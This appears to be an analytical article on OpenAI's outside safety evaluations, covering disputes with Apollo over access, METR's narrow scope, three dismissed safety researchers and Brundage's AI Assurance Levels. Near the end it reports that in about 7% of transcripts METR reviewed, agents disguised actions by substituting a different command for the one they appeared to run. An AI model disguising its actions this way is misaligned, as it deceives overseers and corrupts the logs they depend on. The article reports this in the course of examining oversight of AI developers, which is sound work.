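Critics quickly objected that this was not what Altman had promised. An employee can usually search the company's internal messages or ask a colleague. thezvi notes that the evaluators have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another, and that the company limits whom the evaluators may speak to. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team. Transluce said at the start that its access for the assessment was not comparable to an employee's.

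thezvi's most serious complaint is about the subjects of the four assessments. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could do excellent work on the largest training run and have no reason to notice that the company had skipped a promised test on another model.

OpenAI argues that each engagement should begin with an agreed scope, followed by the access, resources and safety arrangements that the scope requires. It says that there are no standard rules yet for embedded assessments, and that it developed its own with input from the assessors to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the work. It also argues that arrangements should depend on the question being studied, since some investigations need long periods on site with sensitive systems, while others mainly test models about to be released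 or review public documents.

Many of these restrictions are reasonable. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and Anthropic also keeps its model architecture from METR. A defined question also gives evaluators a task they can finish. METR's seven questions were narrow, but it answered them in some detail within three weeks. Six people told to look at anything interesting might have taken much longer to produce anything.

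The company being assessed agrees on the scope with the evaluator before anyone knows what questions the evidence will raise. At OpenAI in August, this prevented METR from investigating the apparent link between the agents' training and their cooperation. A better agreement would let the evaluator investigate such questions unless the company gave a specific reason not to, and would let the evaluator publish any refusal.

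Apollo and OpenAI were publicly arguing about the evaluation's scope within three weeks of the announcement. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was not providing the access it had committed to. According to Infobae's account of TechCrunch's report, he said OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation as covering only one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their creators intend.

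Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were open.

Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to say who is right about the contract. Apollo planned its assessment in two stages and two reports, the first on training incentives, and Chen may have been describing only the start. But if the access stayed as Meinke described it, Apollo could not support all four claims. A single reinforcement learning run might refute the claim about training or provide some evidence for it, but it would reveal almost nothing about what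 models have done during internal use.

Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, reached a similar view in a memo. It judged that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little for Apollo's task, and expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That result would still be useful if Apollo explained why, though much less so if OpenAI's customers remembered only that six outside experts had spent four months at the company.

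### The three dismissed researchers

Embedded evaluators depend heavily on employees who are willing to talk to them. A few weeks before announcing the four agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, over their contact with an outsider. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report.

Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, gives both accounts. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an external AI safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with that researcher. OpenAI dismissed them a week later. It says an internal investigation found that they had broken "clear policies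 for handling sensitive information", and it denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers dispute this. They say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation of what sensitive information they had allegedly mishandled. Korbak says the company told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unapproved channels. The three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about possible new model designs that could speed up progress but make the systems harder to understand or control. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to close a channel to independent oversight.

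The public evidence does not settle the matter. Disappearing messages are consistent with OpenAI's suspicion, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Anthropic withholds details like model architecture even from METR, so OpenAI was not unusual in guarding them. But safety researchers can hardly warn an outsider that a new design will be harder to monitor without revealing something about it.

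Whoever is right, OpenAI's remaining staff have learned that they can be fired for having the wrong conversation with an outside safety researcher. That may make them cautious even with authorised evaluators, particularly when there is a record of the conversation. The private interviews that METR proposed in October would help, as would a written list of what staff may discuss and a promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

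All three see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's commitment and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. The week he left, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" By his account, nobody had a good answer. The three have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but their complaint about the structure largely matches the published terms.

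### How much assurance the arrangements give

Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for such work in January 2026, before any of these pledges. Miles Brundage had led policy research at OpenAI. MINT Research describes the paper, which has 47 co-authors, as the founding framework of his auditing organisation, AVERI. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Its scale, the AI Assurance Levels, runs from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage and his co-authors do not consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible yet, so AAL-1 and AAL-2 are the realistic aims for now.

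Apollo's assessment is the closest of OpenAI's four to AAL-1, because it tests stated claims about selected models over a fixed period. It would fall short if Apollo could not see enough to judge those claims. Transluce examines the quality of OpenAI's tests, which is only one part of an audit, and Goodfire's work hardly counts as an audit. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a better candidate for AAL-2 than anything at OpenAI, because METR can examine Anthropic's practices as well as its models and can publish without approval. But Anthropic chose its own evaluator and decided which subjects to exclude.

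None of the arrangements comes close to the upper levels. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR relied on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, and on its statement that the main model was unavailable even to OpenAI's own researchers. METR saw nothing to contradict the attestation. A longer stay alone would not have ended this reliance. The evaluators would have needed a way to check the records without the company's help, such as logs that nobody at OpenAI could alter.

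The models themselves can also corrupt the evidence. METR estimated that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions by substituting a different command for the one they appeared to run. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. But an auditor aiming for AAL-4 would have to protect the logs from the models under investigation, even at an entirely honest company.
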